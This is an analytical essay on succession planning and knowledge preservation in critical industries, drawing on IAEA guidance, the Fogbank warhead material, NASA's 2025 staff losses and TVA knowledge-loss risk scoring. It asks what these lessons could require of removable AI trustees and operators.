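# Succession planning and knowledge preservation in critical industries, and what they could require of AI trustees

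## What a successor needs in order to take over

Succession planning means preparing people to fill a post before the current holder leaves. Knowledge preservation means keeping the knowledge the post requires, including drawings, procedures and the skill of the people who use them. Both matter most for technologies so dangerous or essential that someone competent must always be running them, such as nuclear power stations or payment systems.

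The practical problem behind them is partly one of power. A government, a customer or a court may have the right to remove the organisation that runs such a technology (the incumbent), but that right is of little use if no other organisation (the successor) can do the job. An incumbent that knows nobody can replace it has little reason to fear dismissal. Whoever holds the right will also hesitate to use it, since a badly run plant may do less harm than one nobody knows how to run. Placing advanced AI under a body that others can dismiss raises the same difficulty.

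A successor needs six things to take over: legal rights, physical and digital access, records, skilled people, suppliers and money. Suppose a town dismisses the company running its water-treatment works and appoints another. For each of the six, the table shows what goes wrong if the new company lacks only that one.

| Missing | What happens at the waterworks |
|---|---|
| Legal rights | The operating permit names the old company, so the new one breaks the law by supplying water. |
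| Physical and digital access | The new staff have the keys to the gate but no administrator password for the control system. |
| Records | The drawings leave out a bypass pipe that the old company added, and untreated water can reach the town through it. |
| Skilled people | Nobody on the new staff has ever treated this river's water after a storm. |
| Suppliers | The chlorine contract was with the old company, and the tanks hold nine days' stock. |
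| Money | Wages fall due on Friday, and the first water bills come in two months later. |

A successor needs all six to run a waterworks, but a determined town can supply some of them much faster than others. It can lend money within days, and a court can transfer a permit, but skill takes longer. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and publishes safety standards for it, has studied this problem for two decades. According to its *Guide to Knowledge Management Strategies and Approaches in Nuclear Energy Organizations* (2022), a new employee may need to work closely with an experienced colleague for several years to learn that colleague's skills.

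Some of what a successor must know may be held outside the site. According to the guide, an organisation's knowledge is in its people, business processes and technology, but a nuclear plant may also depend on knowledge held by designers, manufacturers and contractors. A plant that hands a function to contractors can lose the ability to perform it. In *Interview with Prof. Yanko Yanev CEO, Nuclear Knowledge Management Institute, Vienna*, Yanev, who once headed the IAEA's knowledge management programme, tells Cohen that he calls know-how held by an equipment maker or a specialist one can telephone "relationship knowledge". A successor needs the plant's contacts to have access to this knowledge.

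### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is what people have written down or could write down. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that they cannot fully write down. At the waterworks, the chart that gives the chlorine dose for each rate of flow is explicit. A foreman who sees at a glance that a sensor reading must be wrong, because the river never behaves like that in March, is using tacit knowledge. The IAEA guide gives nearly the same example, the ability to recognise illogical information.

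The guide also places a third kind, implicit knowledge, between the two. This is what a person could write down but has not, such as the symptoms a machine shows before it fails. The category is useful to anyone who drafts duties, because a rule that requires documentation can capture those symptoms before the engineer retires but will not capture the foreman's eye. An inspector who finds a full filing cabinet still does not know whether anyone else has that eye.

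The guide reports a consensus among knowledge-management professionals that most of an organisation's knowledge is tacit. It offers no measurement, and people who manage knowledge for a living have some incentive to believe this. But even if the claim is only partly right, a successor with a complete archive will lack some knowledge that it can't get by reading.

### Three levels of takeover

"Able to take over" can mean any of three levels of ability. At the first level a successor can hold the technology safely or shut it down. At the second it can operate the technology, and at the third it can develop it further.

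Shutting down a nuclear power station stops the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps giving off heat and somebody must keep it cool. A successor at the first level therefore needs to know the emergency procedures, the cooling systems and their power supplies, and how to guard the site. This knowledge is narrow, though not always easy to apply. Yanev told Cohen about the Fukushima Daini plant, which survived the same 2011 earthquake and tsunami that hit its neighbour, Fukushima Daiichi. He credits the knowledge of the people who built and ran Daini. He also mentions a diesel generator that stood higher than the ones flooded at Daiichi, so we can't tell from this case how much the knowledge would have achieved without the generator.

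Running the station day to day takes much more than knowing how to shut the reactor down and keep it cool. Control room operators must be competent in all the conditions the designers anticipated. Maintenance staff must plan and carry out many tests and repairs while keeping the plant safe. Other staff must check that each alteration keeps the plant within its design. A team trained only in shutdown and cooling has had no reason to learn most of this.

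Designing and building a new station takes different knowledge from running an existing one. The IAEA guide describes the knowledge of experienced designers as the hardest tacit knowledge to acquire. It also reports that some countries with first-rate skills in building large nuclear facilities lost many of those skills simply because they stopped building, and that recovering them is slow and expensive. Their existing plants could still keep running. The US nuclear weapons programme had similar trouble when it tried to remake a material code-named Fogbank.

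A successor who is competent at the third level cannot be assumed to be competent at the other two. IAEA's *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations* (2017) notes that operation may not require some of the competences that design does, and that it requires new ones. A good reactor designer, for example, may be unable to work in a control room. A duty to keep a successor ready should therefore name the level or levels it covers, and whoever judges compliance should test each separately. If the clause says only "able to take over", the incumbent has an incentive to prepare the successor only for the easiest level.

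The second level also becomes less useful over time unless the successor receives some of the third. Designers typically planned nuclear plants for 30 to 60 years of operation, and many owners now hope for as many as 80. Over that time, parts become obsolete and regulations change, so plants need modifications. The guide's main example is replacing old control equipment with digital systems. To make such a change safely, engineers must understand the design basis, meaning the functions the facility has to perform and the values that bound its design. A successor may run the plant well at first but be unable to replace a vital component safely ten years later, when its maker has closed and nobody remembers why the original had the rating it did.

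The levels apply roughly to AI. A successor at the first level can secure or switch off a model and guard its weights, which are the numbers set by training that determine what the model does. A successor at the second level can keep the model in service, and one at the third can train a better model.

### Preparing people and keeping what they need

Succession planning and knowledge preservation can each succeed while the other fails. A deputy with ten years' training will struggle if the drawings are wrong, and perfect drawings don't help a town that has no engineers to read them. In his conversation with Cohen about explicit knowledge, Yanev describes a stored report as only information until a reader who understands the subject turns it back into knowledge, which explains why the town can't use its drawings.

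In 2003 the IAEA began rescuing the records of KNK-II, a German experimental fast reactor, with no successor yet in place to use them. The IAEA's *Nuclear Knowledge* (2004), a report by its Director General, says that staff checked the quality of some 500 documents and digitised 268. The wider initiative aimed to build an inventory good enough to support fast reactor development 20 to 40 years later. Somebody will have to train the engineers of the 2030s and 2040s separately, and nobody will know whether the archive contains what they need until they try to use it.

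In the IAEA guide, managers begin succession planning by identifying the key positions, for technical specialists as well as executives. They then find candidates for each position and give them the experience they lack. The guide's glossary describes the goal as filling those positions with "qualified internal candidates, in advance of actual need".

Because the method is designed for internal succession, it assumes that the organisation carries on and only its people change. That suits attrition, the departure of staff through retirement, transfer, resignation or dismissal, which is what worried the nuclear industry. It works much less well when somebody wants to remove the organisation itself, because the well-prepared deputies then work for the company that is leaving. They may move to the successor, and hiring them is often sensible, but a plan that depends on this should include that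 assumption explicitly and give them a reason to stay. Software buyers and financial regulators start instead from the possibility that the whole firm fails.

### Where the IAEA programme came from, and what force it has

The nuclear industry became concerned about succession because many of its first-generation professionals retired or left around the turn of the century, when the industry had stopped growing and fewer students wanted to enter it. The IAEA's *Additional documentation referenced in NTR-2003* reported that undergraduate enrolment in nuclear engineering dropped especially steeply in the United States between 1993 and 2000. It also noted that existing installations would need competent staff for decades whether or not nuclear power expanded.

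Senior officials met to discuss the problem in June 2002, and on 20 September the IAEA's General Conference, the annual meeting of its member states, adopted the resolution *Strengthening the Agency's Activities Related to Nuclear Science, Technology and Applications* (2002). The resolution names education and training for succession planning as one part of the task, and preserving or expanding existing knowledge as the other. It treats the survival of nuclear education as a precondition for any succession planning. The IAEA traces its nuclear knowledge management programme to this resolution. By 2004, the Director General reported a dedicated sub-programme with extra resources, partly funded by a budget increase agreed the year before, and a new Asian network for nuclear education. Since then the agency has published methods, including one for scoring how much knowledge each employee's departure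 would put at risk, and has sent teams to advise individual organisations.

None of this obliges a nuclear operator to do anything. The resolution "requests" the agency's staff to act, within available resources, and "encourages" member states to link their training institutions. The 2022 IAEA guide and the 2017 IAEA report both carry a notice that their guidance is expert opinion, not recommendations backed by a consensus of member states.

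The agency's safety standards have more weight because they reflect an international consensus, but they are not law either. The British regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), says in *The IAEA's International Safety Standards* that they do not bind states. In the standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. One requirement, quoted in the 2022 guide, is that an organisation shall manage its knowledge and information as a resource. A supporting safety guide adds that senior management should preserve organisational knowledge, and capture tacit knowledge so that it can be made explicit. The IAEA's *International Legal Framework for Nuclear Safety* (2022) explains that the agency must apply the standards to its own operations, while states can apply them through national regulations. An operator is legally bound to follow the standards when its own state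 does this.

The *Convention on nuclear safety*, a treaty adopted in 1994, binds the states that join it. Article 11 requires each party to take appropriate steps to ensure that every nuclear installation has adequate money for safety, and enough qualified staff for all safety-related work, throughout its life. Each party reports on how it has carried out its obligations, and the other parties question it at periodic meetings, a process that the IAEA (2024) describes as peer review.

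Article 11 is a useful model for drafters because its duty lasts for the whole life of the installation. But it covers only two of the six needs, people and money. It also does not specify who should employ the qualified staff, so a state could comply fully while relying on a company that no other could replace. If replaceability is the goal, a licence, contract or other enforceable document has to require it.

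### Trustees and operators

An AI trustee is a person or body that controls advanced AI on behalf of others, under terms that allow the trustee to be removed. Its mandate is the full set of those terms, including the grounds on which it loses its power. The operator is the organisation whose staff run the AI from day to day. A trustee may make the final decision on whether a model goes into service without employing anyone who could restart it after a fault. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust counts as a trustee rather than an operator, because it helps to choose the company's directors but does not run its models.

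Nuclear law similarly separates the regulator from the operator. The state sets up a regulator that can impose requirements on the licence holder, but the licence holder employs the people in the control room. The regulator therefore doesn't gain the skills to run a reactor by revoking the licence.

"Replacing the incumbent" in AI could mean replacing the trustee or replacing the operator. If a new trustee takes over and the operator stays, the working knowledge stays too. The new trustee needs legal authority, the means of exercising it, a record of past decisions and the reasons for them, and advisers who can tell when the operator is wrong. If the operator goes, its successor needs all six items on the list, at whichever level of takeover the mandate requires. A mandate that promises "continuity" without specifying which replacement it covers may provide well for a new trustee but not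 at all for a new operator.

The split also makes the trustee depend on the present operator. The trustee cannot hand over knowledge it never had, so it can fulfil a duty to keep a successor operator ready only if it can compel the present operator to keep records, train outsiders and submit to tests. The trustee also cannot safely take the operator's word that others could replace it, because the operator benefits from being irreplaceable and knows the most about whether it is.

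If the trustee tried to solve this by hiring the experts and running the systems itself, it would become the operator. The people with the right to remove it would then face the same difficulty the town faced with its waterworks.

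## What nuclear and aerospace programmes lost when experienced people left

The US nuclear weapons complex and the US space agency, NASA, have both lost many experienced staff, and government auditors have examined the results. After the weapons complex stopped producing one material, nearly everyone who knew how to make it departed over about a decade. NASA lost more than a fifth of its civil servants in under a year, while dozens of major projects were under way.

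### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a nuclear warhead that submarines carry on Trident missiles. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s. In the 1990s the government closed and dismantled the production facilities, except for a small pilot plant for test batches.

In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 warhead to serve another 20 to 30 years. The programme needed a new supply of a material called Fogbank. NNSA could not test a warhead containing a substitute to show that it would work, because the United States had stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992.

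The fullest public account of what followed is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. According to the audit, NNSA no longer knew how to make Fogbank. It had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff with production expertise had retired or left. NNSA recognised this at the outset, seven years before the first refurbished warhead was due, and listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks.

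To manage the risk, NNSA planned to build a new plant early enough to practise for two years before full production. Staff would try out the process in the old pilot plant during construction. NNSA would also develop a substitute that was easier to make, in case Fogbank proved too difficult.

The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) wanted the new plant running by March 2005, but the plant started about a year late. The construction schedule had no slack, and NNSA and its contractor disagreed about how to apply the safety rules. The manager of the W76 warhead programme could not settle the dispute because the people building the plant reported to a different office.

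The pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003, when NNSA moved the plant's funding to other weapons programmes. When work resumed in 2004, staff learned that certain techniques strongly affected the product's quality, but they did less of the work than planned.

NNSA dropped the substitute almost at once. Computer models could not yet show that it would behave exactly like Fogbank, and the Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests. NNSA was also confident it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. In a review of another warhead programme, NNSA itself warned that this kind of reasoning often fails.

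In March 2007 NNSA found problems with the final batches of new Fogbank. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to solve them in time, and NNSA finished the first refurbished W76 in September 2008, a year late. Meanwhile the Navy had to replace ageing parts in its existing warheads.

GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million. Of that, $22 million went on fixing Fogbank production and $23 million on developing the substitute after all. The other $24 million kept the Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles the warheads, on standby with its technicians' skills intact. Some popular accounts give a total of $92 million because they count the substitute twice. But the $69 million understates the cost of letting the capability lapse, because it leaves out what NNSA had always expected to spend on a new plant and two years of practice.

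### An impurity nobody knew about

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the nuclear parts of the refurbished W76, explained the failure in its journal in 2009. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes and summarises the article. Most of the people who had worked on the original process were no longer available, so staff reconstructed it from historical records and ran it in a new plant that met modern health and safety rules. The new Fogbank did not work because it was purer than the original, and the warhead design depended on an impurity in the original.

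The impurity had survived the original purification method and subtly changed the material's structure, and a later production step relied on that change. The new method removed too much of the impurity. Once investigators understood this, the team worked out how much the material needed, added it in a separate step and monitored it.

The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had never documented, tested or controlled the impurity, and had no need to, because their method left it in. Apparently nobody understood why the process worked, so the impurity's role was neither explicit nor tacit knowledge. Interviewing every departing worker would probably not have uncovered it, although their experience might have shortened the search, since the original scientists had seen similar production failures.

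A duty to preserve knowledge that required staff to write down everything they knew would have missed the impurity. Making small batches regularly would have been more likely to reveal it, because a change in the purification method would have spoiled a batch while some of the original staff were still there.

Thorough documentation can also go unused. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made the plutonium cores of American warheads from 1952 to 1989 and, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, documented everything. When it closed, the records went into boxes and then a vault, and the weapons complex nearly forgot them.

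### Lost expertise or bad management

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces a statement in which NNSA wrote that it "did not lose the recipe for Fogbank or forget how to produce it". The agency attributed the trouble to the normal difficulty of building a complex production line from nothing, but conceded that the retirement of experienced staff had complicated the work. NNSA may well have had every written step, but the steps were not enough, because staff who worked from the records in a new plant produced unusable material.

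Other critics blamed the managers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the GAO audit pointed to poor planning and managerial incompetence, and objected to journalists using Fogbank to cast doubt on the whole refurbishment programme. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* went further, arguing that restarting production had only needed some emphasis. Both groups had a stake in the answer, because supporters of a new warhead design had cited Fogbank as a sign that refurbishing old warheads could not work for ever. That argument would be much weaker if the only problem was mismanagement.

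The GAO audit supports the critics on the delay. GAO concluded that the delay and extra cost might have been avoided if NNSA had followed its own plan, and noted that the programme's delay was almost exactly as long as the plant's. NNSA had estimated that it needed two years to perfect the process. The plant opened around March 2006, and by NNSA's account successful production began in spring 2008, about two years later. If the plant had opened on time and the work had taken just as long, NNSA would have had usable Fogbank in spring 2007, some months before its September deadline.

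But better management would not have spared NNSA the two years of practice it needed after letting the capability go. One of the management failures was also partly due to lost experience. The Fogbank plant was the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in 30 years, and GAO thought the lack of recent practice in running such projects had made problems more likely. The audit therefore suggests that the recovery was slow and expensive because NNSA had lost the expertise, and that poor management delayed it further.

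The same audit describes a luckier case, the B61 bomb, which contained a plastic that NNSA no longer manufactured. NNSA planned to reuse the old plastic but found that it failed under certain conditions. It then tried and failed to develop a better one, which added $11 million to the programme's cost. NNSA avoided a long delay because the military dropped the requirement that the old plastic could not meet, and because bombs being dismantled supplied enough of it. The government had also cut the number of bombs to be refurbished by about two-thirds.

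That requirement dated from the 1960s. The military should have reviewed it in 2001 or 2002 but did not change it until 2006, so NNSA spent years trying to satisfy a condition that no longer applied. The officer the Air Force appointed to oversee the work lacked the technical and managerial expertise to do it. The Air Force did not object that tests were missing until NNSA was preparing for full production. An AI trustee without competent advisers could miss an operator's difficulties in the same way.

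### NASA's departures in 2025

In early 2025 the administration directed federal agencies to shrink, so NASA offered staff early retirement, payments of up to $25,000 for leaving, and a scheme that kept people on full pay until an agreed departure date. GAO's *NASA* (2026) reports that the agency had lost more than 4,000 civil servants, about 22% of the total, by January 2026. Because staff chose whether to accept these offers, NASA had limited control over which skills it lost.

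Some NASA centres lost a far larger share of their staff than others. NASA lost 34% of its civil servants in Maryland, where Goddard Space Flight Center is based, and 17% in Alabama, where Marshall Space Flight Center is based. These data are by state, and figures for each centre may differ. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, which Caltech runs for NASA, announced layoffs of about 10% of its staff in October 2025, after a larger round the year before. Together the three centres manage 23 of NASA's 36 major projects (those that cost more than $250 million), including nine science projects at Goddard.

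The reductions also took place under the president's proposal to cancel 19 of the 36 projects and cut NASA's funding by about a quarter. Congress did not adopt the proposal and kept funding roughly level, which left NASA with money for projects it no longer had the right staff to run.

Of the 36 projects, 25 reported that the reductions had affected them. In most cases the remaining civil servants took over the work of those who had gone, but some projects had more trouble:

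- The programme building the Space Launch System (SLS), NASA's Moon rocket, lost almost 20% of its civil servants.
- The Orion crew capsule programme lost about 10% and had difficulty filling several key posts during a hiring freeze.
- DAVINCI, a planned mission to Venus, lost leaders in management and engineering and could not replace them that year. It scaled back work intended to reduce technical risk so that it could keep to its schedule. Funding in 2026 allowed it to restore its staffing.

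The cost and schedule figures look much better. Of the 18 projects in development, the phase in which NASA builds and tests hardware, only two reported new delays in the past year, of one month each. Three reported new cost overruns, totalling $501.4 million. Orion and an SLS upgrade accounted for about 98% of that, and GAO links their overruns to late components and a launch delay it had already reported in June 2025. It does not mention staff losses as a cause. In April 2026 NASA flew astronauts around the Moon in Orion and brought them home safely. Officials said they had taken steps to protect that mission from the staff cuts.

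These are changes over a single year. NASA's projects in development had already accumulated overruns of nearly $4.7 billion and delays of 14 years against their original budgets and schedules.

### How to read the mixed result

The figures are good evidence that the departures did not cause immediate, widespread failure. NASA lost 22% of its civil servants, and most of the projects it was building did not slip that year. Colleagues can evidently cover for one another for a while. Contractors may also have helped, because NASA relies on them even for some core functions and the 22% does not include them.

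The figures are much weaker evidence that the departures did no harm. They generally describe the situation in January 2026, when the last of these people left. NASA personnel officials told GAO that the effect had "not yet been fully realized". Most projects also hold spare time and money, which can absorb early problems before they cause delays or overruns.

The figures also leave out the 17 major projects, half of the total, that are still at the design stage and have no approved budget or date to miss. DAVINCI is one of these, so its loss of leaders and reduced work on risk could not have appeared in the results. Five of the six Moon programme projects in development were having their estimates revised, mainly because NASA had changed its plans, and those estimates may not yet include any delay caused by staffing.

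The count of 25 affected projects has weaknesses too. It relies on self-reports from the projects, and a manager who wants permission to hire has a reason to report harm. It also counts a project whose staff are busier the same as one that has lost its chief engineer. To isolate the effect of the departures, GAO would have needed to compare these projects with similar ones that kept their staff.

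Such damage can appear slowly, as an earlier mission shows. Psyche, a spacecraft bound for a metal-rich asteroid, launched a year late in October 2023, partly because the project was short of staff in critical positions. NASA added about $132 million to its development costs. Psyche's troubles also helped to delay VERITAS, a Venus mission, by at least three years, though a review of VERITAS at the time of the shortage would have found nothing wrong. Psyche's problem was a shortage of staff, however, rather than a mass departure.

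After the departures, NASA's administrator ordered managers in February 2026 to identify missing expertise and develop training and mentoring. The SLS programme was analysing its succession planning after losing almost a fifth of its civil servants. If NASA had done this work before people left, it would have known which of them to try hardest to keep.

Recruitment may not quickly replace the experienced people who left. A new scheme, NASA Force, offers two-year appointments that the agency can make permanent. The IAEA guide estimates that a newcomer may need several years beside an experienced colleague, so many recruits would probably still be learning when their terms end. NASA may also struggle to pay for permanent posts, since the president's 2027 budget request again proposed cutting its funding by more than 20%.

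### Workforce planning at the weapons laboratories

Seventeen years after the Fogbank audit, NNSA still lacked a reliable estimate of the scientific workforce it would need. An internal review in 2022 had recommended a long-term plan for investing in both research facilities and the people who use them. NNSA completed the plan in July 2024. According to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), the plan identified 46 facility investments and ranked them by importance and urgency, but did not fully assess the workforce.

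NNSA had asked the contractors who run its sites, and who employ about 59,000 people, how much extra money they would need for scientific staff over 20 years. Their answers came to $1.2 billion a year, more than NNSA had expected to spend on staff, equipment and facilities together. The laboratories had also interpreted the question differently, and two of them thought they could count staff under a separate heading meant for things such as equipment and materials. NNSA judged the figures unreliable and left them out of a wider plan for its buildings so that it could meet the plan's deadline. It had no plans to return to them until GAO recommended a full analysis, and it has since described how it intends to respond.

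None of this proves that the laboratories are short of scientists. The contractors may have asked for too much, since they would receive the money, or NNSA may have expected too little. NNSA, the agency responsible for the weapons, cannot tell which. A duty to report staffing needs may therefore produce numbers that the overseer can't use. A drafter can reduce this risk by defining which staff and costs the operator must count, and by having someone independent check the figures.

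### Gradual and sudden loss

An employer can estimate when people will retire and have successors work beside them before they leave. But nothing forces it to do so, especially if nobody is using the skill. The people who made Fogbank left while the United States was not making it, so nobody saw a batch spoil and realised the skill was gone. A useful duty would require the incumbent to show at fixed intervals that its current staff can still do the task, preferably by having them do it.

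A mass departure is immediately obvious, but it leaves little time to pass on knowledge, and people who might have covered for a colleague may leave in the same month. Organisations therefore have to prepare beforehand, for example by having a second person who can fill each critical post. A mandate could also require the incumbent to notify its overseer when departures from those posts pass a set number, because an annual review might find the problem only after everyone had gone.

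Replacing an operator could be more abrupt than anything NASA went through. About 78% of NASA's civil servants stayed, and they knew the projects well enough to take over the work of colleagues who left. A dismissed operator might take nearly all of its staff with it. NASA's fairly calm first year is therefore weak evidence of how a new operator would cope.

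## How to find out which knowledge is at risk

NASA's managers tried to identify missing expertise after the people who had it were gone. To identify it before they leave, an operator has to know which skills its work depends on, who has them and when those people may leave. The IAEA's 2017 report on knowledge loss describes the nuclear industry's best-known method for finding this out. Managers start with the organisation's goals and work down to the people who help meet those goals. Separately, they score every employee in what the IAEA calls a knowledge loss risk assessment.

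The scoring comes from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US government-owned power producer that runs three nuclear plants. Kosilov's *Case Study on Knowledge Loss Risk Assessment* (2011) reports that the TVA cut its nuclear staff from 13,900 to about 3,200 between 1980 and 2006. It offered retirement incentives and hired few young people. By the late 1990s its average employee was nearly 47 and its average retiree was 55, according to *Approach of TVA nuclear to retaining critical knowledge in an ageing workforce* (2006). That paper dates the scheme to 2002, while Kosilov dates it to 2000.

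The IAEA published the scoring as general guidance for managers in *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations* (2006) and kept it almost unchanged in a 2017 report. Most published accounts of how well it works come from people who designed or promoted it. The 2017 report says that the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) used it successfully, but also that implementation is often a weak point, and it doesn't compare plants that used the scoring with plants that didn't. *Succession Planning*, a more independent audit by the TVA's inspector general, called the TVA a recognised best-practice organisation for retaining knowledge, but recommended that it finish putting the scheme into effect.

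### From goals to people

Managers begin by mapping the organisation's goals, the processes that serve each goal, and the competences each process needs. The IAEA's list of competences for running a nuclear plant includes reactor operations, water chemistry and spent fuel management. Managers then compare the number of people each competence needs with the number they have.

The IAEA gives the example of a five-person unit that runs a training simulator. One employee is about to retire, and two more will move to other jobs within six months.

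| Competence | People needed | People who have it now | People left after the three departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Turbine | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Electrical | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Licensing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Instrumentation and control | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The IAEA's version shows one person remaining with reactor competence. But only two employees have that competence, and both are among the three who are leaving, so the correct figure appears to be zero.

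The bottom row shows why an operator needs the map as well as the individual scores. Nobody in the unit knows instrumentation and control, so there is no employee to score and the gap would never appear in a list of people at risk.

The matrix can also make a unit look stronger than it is. One of the employees who will move has three of the five competences, so that one departure will leave fewer people covering all three. The IAEA advises managers to assume that each person covers only one competence, although its example does not do this. On that assumption, the unit needs ten people and has five.

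A map that starts from current goals will leave out skills that nobody is using. A list of the US weapons complex's active processes in the 1990s, for example, would not have included making Fogbank. The IAEA tells managers to include planned projects, but that would have helped only if somebody had already planned to refurbish the warhead that used Fogbank. A duty to map competences should therefore specify the goals that the map starts from. For a duty to keep a successor ready, those goals would be the levels of takeover it covers.

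### Scoring each employee

The individual assessment gives each employee two scores from 1 to 5. The attrition factor measures how soon the employee may leave, and the position factor measures how hard they would be to replace.

| Score | Attrition factor: expected departure | Position factor: what the employee knows |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This year or next | Critical, unique and undocumented knowledge; 3–5 years to train a replacement, and nobody is ready |
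| 4 | Third year | Critical knowledge, with some documentation or a few people at other sites who share it; 2–4 years to train |
| 3 | Fourth year | Important knowledge that is in documents or that others on site share; 1–2 years to train |
| 2 | Fifth year | Less critical knowledge, or work that follows clear procedures; under a year to train |
| 1 | Sixth year or later | Common knowledge; recruits who have it are easy to find |

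The attrition factor comes from the date the employee gives or from an estimate based on age and length of service. The employee's manager sets the position factor and should consider informal roles, such as being the person everyone calls when a machine fails.

Kosilov describes two TVA specialists who show what the position factor is meant to capture. One is an expert on electrical cables and the other on the strength and vibration of structures, and both represent the TVA on industry committees. But the cable expert is the only person who can work out why a cable failed, while two colleagues share most of the structures expert's knowledge. The TVA would have much more trouble replacing the cable expert, although an outsider might think the two equally important.

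Managers multiply the two factors to get a total, which determines what they should do.

| Total | IAEA's label | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 20–25 | High priority | Act at once: make a dated plan for replacing the employee, including training and time working beside them |
| 16–19 | Priority | Plan how and when to replace the employee |
| 10–15 | High importance | Look ahead to how the organisation will fill the post, for example by recruiting graduates |
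| 1–9 | Important | Note what the post does and decide whether it needs a replacement |

At the TVA's Sequoyah plant, for example, an engineer about to leave was an expert in pipe-analysis software that no other plant used. A few colleagues knew something about it, so the engineer's position factor was 4. Multiplied by an attrition factor of 5, that gave a total of 20, just enough for the top band.

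Now take three imaginary employees at one plant:

- A maintenance planner retires this year. Colleagues know the work, and a recruit could learn it in two years. The total is 5 × 3 = 15.
- A physicist is the only person who understands how the plant calculates the behaviour of its reactor core, and will retire in the fifth year. The total is 2 × 5 = 10.
- An instrument engineer aged 38 is the only person who understands an old control system, and has no plans to leave. The total is 1 × 5 = 5.

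The planner gets the highest total, although the plant could replace the planner most easily. The physicist's total of 10 means managers need only look ahead. But a replacement needs three to five years of training and the physicist has four or five years left, so managers may need to start this year. The instrument engineer falls in the lowest band, but if the engineer took a good offer from another employer next month, nobody left at the plant would understand the control system.

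### Weaknesses of the scores

The instrument engineer is a common case. Kosilov gives the TVA's 2007 scores for about 11,800 people across the whole company. Only 48 had a position factor of 5, and 30 of those had a total of 5 because nobody expected them to leave for years. Another 65 people had a position factor of 2, meaning a newcomer could learn their work in under a year, but they scored one band higher because they were about to leave.

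To deal with this, the IAEA adds a rule that managers should prepare a retention plan (a dated list of what an expert knows and who will learn it) for anyone with a position factor of 5, whatever their total. The physicist and the instrument engineer would both get one. A drafter who copied the table of totals into a mandate but left out this rule would exempt most of the people whose loss would hurt the operator most. The rule also doesn't cover people with a position factor of 4. The TVA had 226 of them with no expected departure, and each had a total of only 4.

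Sequoyah seems to have adopted the rule late. *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations* (Boyles, 2006) describes the plant's first assessment, in November 2003, which put ten people in the top band. Two of them retired after the plant had recorded what they knew. Four others dropped out of the band because they had postponed their retirement, in some cases by four years, although their knowledge was as rare as before. The account mentions plans for the five employees with a position factor of 5 only as a next step.

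The result therefore depends heavily on a date that the employee supplies and can change. The TVA's inspector general recommended explaining to employees why their retirement dates mattered and how the company used them. Even when employees give honest dates, a forecast of retirements does little to predict resignations, and it would have done little to predict who would accept NASA's offers in 2025.

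The band for 16 to 19 also contains only one possible score, 16, because no two whole numbers from 1 to 5 multiply to 17, 18 or 19. Everyone in the band therefore scored 4 on both factors, and the TVA had 34 such people. This does little harm, but it suggests that nobody derived the bands from the risks they are supposed to represent.

Managers also tend to give high position factors to their best performers. Someone can be excellent at a job that many others could do, so the IAEA recommends that managers review the ratings together. When Sequoyah updated its retirement dates in the summer of 2005, five more people appeared to belong in the top band, and the review team removed all five. The team may well have been right, but Boyles does not describe any outside check. If a mandate attached costs to every high rating, managers would have a reason to rate people too low, and an outsider would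 need to check a sample of the ratings.

Boyles (2008), who helped design the TVA's scheme, listed "less at-risk knowledge than suspected" among its lessons in a later talk with the same title. The scores fit that conclusion, since only 0.4% of people had a position factor of 5. But people get a 5 only if their knowledge is critical, unique and undocumented, and no replacement is ready.

ČEZ, which runs two nuclear plants in the Czech Republic, used different criteria. It rated knowledge for uniqueness, future usefulness and risk of loss, and identified about 80 experts at each plant. The TVA found far fewer in its whole company, so a low count may reflect strict criteria rather than a low risk of losing knowledge.

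### Two ways to repair the scoring

Palo Verde, a large nuclear plant in Arizona, scores how unique and how critical each person's knowledge is, and uses the scores to decide who needs a plan. This lets it identify experts who are far from retirement. In 2009 it rated 10 of its 2,441 employees as high risk. A year later it rated 36, although its workforce had shrunk slightly. Managers had probably become better at recognising the risk or stricter in rating it, since the plant's knowledge could hardly have become so much more fragile in a year. An overseer should be cautious about reading a trend into the first few years of scores.

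South Africa's Koeberg plant kept the multiplication but changed the rule for action. Under its August 2023 standard, Eskom's *Knowledge Loss Risk Management*, managers use a grid of uniqueness against criticality to find the position factor, which has a maximum of 4. They must interview an employee and make a plan if the total is at least 11 or the position factor is at least 3.

At Koeberg the physicist and the instrument engineer would both have a position factor of 4 and need plans. The planner would score at most 10 and would not need one, although a manager could still choose to make one. These results match the difficulty of replacing each person much better than the IAEA's totals do. Koeberg's rule is probably the best published starting point for a drafter who wants to use scores.

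### Counting the people who have each skill

A simpler approach is to count the people who have each critical skill on the map. If *n* people have a skill, each has the same chance *p* of leaving within a year, and one person's departure does not affect another's, then the chance that all of them leave within the year is *pⁿ*.

The table uses two rates, 7% and NASA's 22%. The 7% comes from Boyles's figures for Sequoyah in the 2005 financial year, some of them forecasts, which show 62 departures from a staff of about 870. The last column assumes that 22% leave every year for three years, the minimum training time under the IAEA's top position factor, and that nobody trains a replacement.

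| People with the skill | All leave in one year, at 7% | All leave in one year, at 22% | All leave within three years, at 22% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 22% | 53% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 4.8% | 28% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 15% |

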